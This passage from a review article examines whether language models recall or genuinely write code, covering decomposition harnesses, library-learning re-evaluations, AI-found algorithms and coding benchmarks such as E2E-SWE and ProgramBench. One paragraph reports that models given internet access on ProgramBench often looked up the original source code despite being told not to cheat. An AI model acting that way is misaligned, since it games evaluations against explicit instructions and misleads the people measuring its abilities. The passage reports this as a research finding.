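- keep the whole faulty program and ask for a second program that corrects its output
- keep the last step, which joins two pieces of text, work out what those pieces should have been, and ask for a program to produce each one

All three methods worked on this address. To test them on hard cases, the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-4o had failed on its first attempt and in up to four rounds of correcting its own program. At least one method solved 210 of the remaining 665 tasks (31.6%). With Excel formulas instead of Python, at least one method solved 223 of 1,134 (19.7%).

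GPT-4o could evidently write the missing piece in many of these cases, but no control gave it the same number of further ordinary attempts. If GPT-4o had a 10% chance of solving each task on each try, it would fail five independent tries 59% of the time, and five more tries would solve 41% of the remaining tasks. Real retries are less independent, but GPT-4o would probably have solved some of the 210 just by trying again. The 665 cases also come from at most 327 different tasks, because the researchers divided each task's examples in 18 ways.

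### Letting the harness do the combining

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* uses a harness to split tasks and join the results. In its main design, the Recursive Language Model (RLM), a long input stays outside the model. The model writes short programs that cut the input into pieces, call a model on each piece and combine the answers. Each call receives a familiar kind of prompt, even if the task as a whole is new.

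The researchers trained Qwen3-30B on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the RLM, scores on the long versions closely followed scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short tasks but much worse on the long ones. A harness that could run programs but not call a model on the pieces did well when ordinary code could solve the task. It did worse when the task required reading and judging every piece, so calling a model on the pieces added a benefit beyond running programs.

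Without training, the RLM lowered Qwen3-30B's average on eight other benchmarks from 22.6 to 15.3 but raised the stronger Qwen3.8-27B's from 30.5 to 46.1. Part of this gain came from access to the input. One benchmark has 456 million tokens of documents, far more than the model can read at once, and the model scored zero on it without the RLM. Excluding that benchmark, the RLM raised the average from 34.8 to 43.4.

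Another experiment joined four tasks into a chain, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. A specially trained model, RLM-27B, solved 97.5% of the tasks in the source set when given them one at a time. If its success on each task were independent, it would complete 0.975⁴, or about 90%, of the chains, but it completed only 55.2%. The researchers then trained it to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of the harness, which raised the completion rate to 77.5%. Giving it a hint to do this, without the training, lowered the rate from 55.2% to 47.2%.

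The 97.5% is probably a little high, since the researchers chose tasks that the model had solved. But the model's true rate would have to be about 86% to bring the baseline down to 55%. The tasks and answers were the same throughout, so memorised answers don't explain why a fresh start helped. However, most of these tasks involve searching or analysing long documents, and none of the experiments used a code-writing benchmark.

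### Libraries that nobody reused

Some systems save the parts they create to reuse later. LEGO-Prover collects lemmas (small proved results) for later proofs, and TroVE collects Python functions for answering mathematics questions. Both reportedly outperformed simpler methods. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) checked whether reuse was the reason.

LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but its final proofs reused only one of them verbatim, and only once. TroVE reused functions from its library in only three correct answers to 3,201 questions. TroVE makes 15 attempts at each question and picks the most common answer. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues blocked its library but kept the 15 attempts, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, for example from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory. When they gave LEGO-Prover a separate library for every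 theorem, it proved one fewer theorem in a small test of 12. They attribute most of the gains to self-correction in LEGO-Prover and to voting among many answers in TroVE.

*LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), by the same researchers, compares how much computing LEGO-Prover and a simpler method use. With GPT-4o and 50 attempts per theorem, LEGO-Prover proved 29.3% of a sample and the simpler method proved 23.1%, but each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computing. When both methods used the same amount, LEGO-Prover proved 23.8%, and its advantage practically disappeared. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) likewise attributes TroVE's benefit to extra computing.

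These results are evidence against reuse across problems, but not against splitting a single problem. LEGO-Prover did use some of its lemmas in the proofs they were written for. With GPT-4o-mini, 47 of 189 successful proofs contained the name of a lemma the system had supplied, and 13 contained the whole lemma.

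## Can models write programs they cannot have seen?

Xia and colleagues suggest that models memorise or recover outputs they have seen. This could mean that models can do nothing else, in which case a single clear success on something new would refute it. It could also mean only that recall explains many of their successes. Impressive exceptions would not refute this weaker claim, however many there were. Testing it requires success rates on material that is unlikely to have been in a model's training data.

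### An algorithm nobody had found

The clearest success on something new comes from theoretical computer science and concerns the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Suppose a company wants to link four houses by cable. Joining A to B costs 1, B to C costs 2, A to C costs 3 and C to D costs 4. The minimum spanning tree uses the links that cost 1, 2 and 4, for a total of 7. It omits the link from A to C because B already connects those houses.

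A textbook method goes through the links from cheapest to most expensive and keeps each one that doesn't close a loop. Because it has to sort the links, it takes longer than linear time (time proportional to the number of links). In 1995, researchers reached linear time with an algorithm that makes random choices. The best deterministic algorithm, which makes no random choices, was slower by a factor that grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 in practice. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that removing that factor was a huge open problem for decades and that his wife spent roughly two years on it.

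Khanna, Putterman and Song solved this problem in November 2026 in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, they write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to check the result carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

Recitation can't explain this, because no solution had been published. Functional recall can't easily explain it either, because the logic would have had to be in the training data while specialists were still searching for it.

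Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran had already found a deterministic algorithm that works by comparing costs, and proved that no other of that kind could beat it by more than a constant factor. They couldn't determine how fast it was. If the new algorithm also works by comparing costs, theirs must have run in linear time all along. Anyone who had read their work, including the model, may therefore have been able to write a program with the best possible speed. But the model can't have recalled a proof that linear time is enough, because nobody had one.

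The new algorithm may also be built from known parts. The 1995 algorithm combined two older methods, one of them from 1926, but that alone doesn't make it memorised.

Another example came a month earlier. A satisfiability problem asks whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that a list of conditions all hold. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. The exponential-time hypothesis, which dates from 1999, states that when each condition involves three variables, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI announced an algorithm whose exponent grows only as

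n log log n / √(log n).

This divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the algorithm eventually runs faster than 2^(cn) for every fixed c. OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Researchers had derived many other results by assuming the hypothesis, so a model that only repeated the literature would have been more likely to repeat that assumption than to refute it.

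These results refute the strong claim for models of late 2026. They provide little evidence about GPT-4 in 2024, and a few celebrated successes are not enough to estimate a success rate.

### Whole programs from a description

*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models could build a complete software project from a written specification, across 186 tasks. The model starts with an empty folder and no internet access. Each task corresponds to a public GitHub project, but the specification and hidden tests are new. The projects have a median of about 7,400 lines of code. The median task has 38 tests, and the model's program must pass all of them.

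Claude Opus 5 did best of the 13 models, solving 67.7% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved 65.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 61.2% and the weakest model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, 11.7%.

Faulty tasks seem to have had little effect on these scores. A judge model reviewed the failures in 744 attempts by four models and, in 29 attempts, attributed at least one failure to a faulty task. Ignoring those failures would have turned 16 attempts (2.2%) into successes. The judge, Claude Opus 5, was also one of the four models, so it was partly assessing its own work.

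Because the original projects are public, a model could have trained on their code. To look for recitation, Ding and colleagues extracted every sequence of 12 consecutive tokens from the model's code and from the original. Their measure, 12-gram containment, is

|G ∩ R| / |G|,

where G is the collection of sequences in the generated code and R the collection in the reference code. If a program contains 1,000 such sequences and 300 of them also occur in the original, its containment is 30%. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

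| Model | Tasks solved | Highest containment on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 98% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98% | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98% | 24 | 8 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45.2% | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 92% | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 95% | 4 | 2 |
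| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33% | 0 | 0 |

Three Claude models each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks. The specifications can't have forced them to write code so close to the original, because eight of the 13 models had the same specifications and didn't exceed 33% on any task. The three models must have been reciting substantial amounts of code.

Recitation doesn't seem to have helped the models much. Fable 5's success rate was 0.6 points lower on the tasks above 50% than on the other tasks, while Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher and Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher. Opus 5 had only 25 such tasks, so the standard error on its difference is about nine points, and even that advantage could be chance. Leaving those tasks out would lower its overall score by little more than one point. If Opus 5 could have solved none of them without recitation, it would still have solved about 107 of the 186 tasks.

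A program can have high containment and still fail, because one mistake in thousands of recited lines is enough to fail a test. The measure also divides by the length of the model's code, not the original's, so a model that copies 2,000 lines of a 10,000-line project and writes nothing else scores 100% even though four-fifths of the project is missing.

The comparison may still underestimate the benefit of recitation. If models recite more on tasks they would otherwise fail more often, recitation could help a great deal and still leave the two success rates equal. Each model attempted every task four times, so it would be fairer to compare high-containment and low-containment attempts at the same task.

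Low containment is weaker evidence than high containment. Changing every twelfth token of a copied program, for instance by renaming variables, would reduce its containment to zero while leaving 92% of its tokens unchanged. The measure could also miss functional recall altogether, as text overlap did in Meeus and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's results therefore show that a model can solve most of these tasks without reciting the original project, but not that it worked out the logic afresh.

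### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

In Yang, Lieret and colleagues' *ProgramBench* (2026), the model receives a program that it can run but not read, and the program's documentation. The model has to write source code that behaves the same way, in any programming language and without internet access. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. Where the documentation is unclear, the model can run the original to check, so the tests rarely depend on details it could not have found.

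None of the nine models reproduced any program completely. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

The ProgramBench results are from May 2026, before the strongest models in E2E-SWE came out, but newer models don't fully explain the difference in scores. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 22.6% of the tasks in E2E-SWE and none in ProgramBench. The number of tests per task probably accounts for much of this gap. If tests failed independently, a model that passes all 38 tests on 22.6% of E2E-SWE tasks would pass each test about 96% of the time. The median ProgramBench task has 770 tests, and at that rate the model would practically never pass them all. Real tests overlap, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but a model can still write a lot of working code and score zero on ProgramBench.

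Some models also stopped early. In 98.1% of runs, the model submitted its program before reaching any limit. GPT-5.4 typically issued 17 commands per task and wrote nearly all its code in one go, so its low score may partly reflect how little work it did.

The benchmark's results count against one simple version of the memorisation account, in which models do well on any program whose code they have seen. FFmpeg and PHP are famous public projects whose source code is very likely to be in the training data, yet both were among the programs that models could not write. Models did better on small tools such as the file finder fzf. The more successful programs also did not look much like copies. Among those that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, against 3,068 for the originals, and models usually used three files where the human programmers had used 15.

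To prevent recitation more directly, Yang and colleagues repeated the test but required models to use a different programming language from the original. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse. The three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the other models' scores hardly changed.

The Claude models may have lost access to code they remembered, or they may write worse programs in their second choice of language. The GPT models' improvement shows that the choice of language matters for reasons other than memory. Under the rule, the share of programs written in Python rose from 36% to 51%, and the GPT models may do better in Python than in the languages they had chosen. Changing the language also does not prevent functional recall.

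Four models with internet access often looked for the original code, even though they were told not to cheat. For three of them, a panel of judge models flagged 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks, so the true rates are uncertain.

### Problems newer than the model

Researchers can also compare a model's success on problems published before and after its training cutoff, the date when its developers stopped collecting training data.

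*Perish or Flourish* (2026), a study of functional programming languages, compared GPT-4o's success on problems from before and after its training cutoff. GPT-4o is close in age to the models in EvoEval. In Java, it solved 52.0% of the earlier problems but only 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, its success rate dropped from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, its success rate stayed low and stable. If the later problems were simply harder, success should have fallen in those languages too, although low scores leave less room to fall.

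GPT-4o still solved about a third of the later Java problems, whose published solutions it can't have seen. If these were as hard as the earlier problems, remembered solutions would account for 19 percentage points of its 52% success rate on the earlier ones, or somewhat more than a third of its successes. Most of those successes would still need another explanation. Functional recall of similar older problems could partly explain its successes on both the earlier and later problems.

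Studies of newer models have found smaller drops or none. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) divided 1,000 data-science tasks by whether the Stack Overflow question behind each one appeared before or after June 2024. Across 16 models, success was on average 3.5% lower on the later tasks. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.6% to 60.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 59.3% to 63.5%. Only 96 tasks were from the later period, so each model's score on them has a margin of error of about ten points. The study also used the same date for every model, so a model whose training data runs past June 2024 may have seen many of the later questions.

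*InteractBench* (2026), a set of competitive programming problems in which the program has to discover hidden information, found no sudden drop in six models' success as problems became more recent. However, each point on its curves averages success on all problems from a given year onwards, so neighbouring points share most of their problems. This smooths out any drop, so a moderate effect of memorisation could easily go unnoticed.

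A decline after the cutoff may also mean that the problems became harder. Researchers can check this by including models whose training data extends past all the problems. These models could have seen both old and new problems, so a decline in their scores probably comes from difficulty. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) used such controls with contest problems from LiveCodeBench. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, the estimated advantage on problems from before the cutoff was 5.1 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of −1.3 to 11.5.

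The researchers then repeated the comparison as if the model's cutoff had been in April or May 2024 instead of July, and the apparent advantage grew to 7.9 and 10.3 points. If memorisation had stopped at the real cutoff, the advantage should have been clearest there. The researchers suggest that solutions to contests from spring 2024 may have entered the training data more diffusely, and they don't claim to have detected an effect of the cutoff.

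This method is becoming harder to use. According to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (October 2026), the training data of some leading models runs to June 2026, which leaves only a few months of newer problems. Developers also add data after the first stage of training. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has a cutoff of September 2025 for the first stage and May 2026 for later training, so a problem from January 2026 would be newer than the first cutoff but not the second. DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot state no cutoff in the sources the review examined.

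### Private code

Researchers can avoid the shortage of recent problems by testing models on code that a company has never published, because that code can be years old and still absent from a model's training data. But if a model does worse on private code than on public code, recall of the public solutions is only one possible reason.

A private project may use internal libraries and conventions that aren't documented anywhere the model can look. An experienced programmer who had just joined the company would also struggle with them. The model may also know public libraries well without remembering any particular solution. Private tasks may be harder, because they involve larger codebases or vaguer requests than the tasks people select for public benchmarks.

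Adding new public tasks to the comparison would help to separate these causes. Suppose a model solves 60% of old public tasks, 50% of public tasks published after its training cutoff and 40% of private ones. If the tasks are equally difficult for a programmer who knows the project, memorised solutions could explain the drop from old to new public tasks. They can't explain the further drop on private tasks, because the training data included solutions to neither the new public tasks nor the private ones. Missing context or lack of familiarity with the project would be a better explanation. Giving the model the company's internal documentation would show how much of this second drop comes from missing context.

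Developers who sell models or coding tools sometimes report results on their own private benchmarks. Outsiders can't inspect the tasks, check the tests or match the difficulty, so these results are useful mainly for suggesting what independent researchers might test.

### New programs from familiar parts

A program can be new even if every part of it is familiar, as is the case in most professional programming. A booking system for a particular clinic may be new, but it consists of forms, database queries and date calculations that programmers have written many times. A model could supply each part by functional recall and still have to work out how the parts fit together.

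A recent publication date guarantees less than this, because a new contest problem may be an old exercise with a different story. The comparisons of problems from before and after a cutoff also don't test composition, because many of the problems need only one main method and the studies don't record whether a model can carry out the steps separately.

E2E-SWE and ProgramBench require composition. A working database tool has to read commands, store records and report errors, and its parts must use compatible data formats. The best models completed about two-thirds of the E2E-SWE projects, which is evidence against a general inability to combine familiar parts. But neither benchmark tests the parts alone, so we can't calculate a composition percentage or an independence baseline. When a model fails, we can't tell whether the cause was one difficult component or the way several components interact.

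Researchers could measure the baseline by having the model write each component with correct versions of the others in place. To make the whole project new as well, they could combine requirements from two public projects into a specification that neither satisfies. A model that reproduced either project would fail, and one that recalled the parts would still have to work out how to join them.
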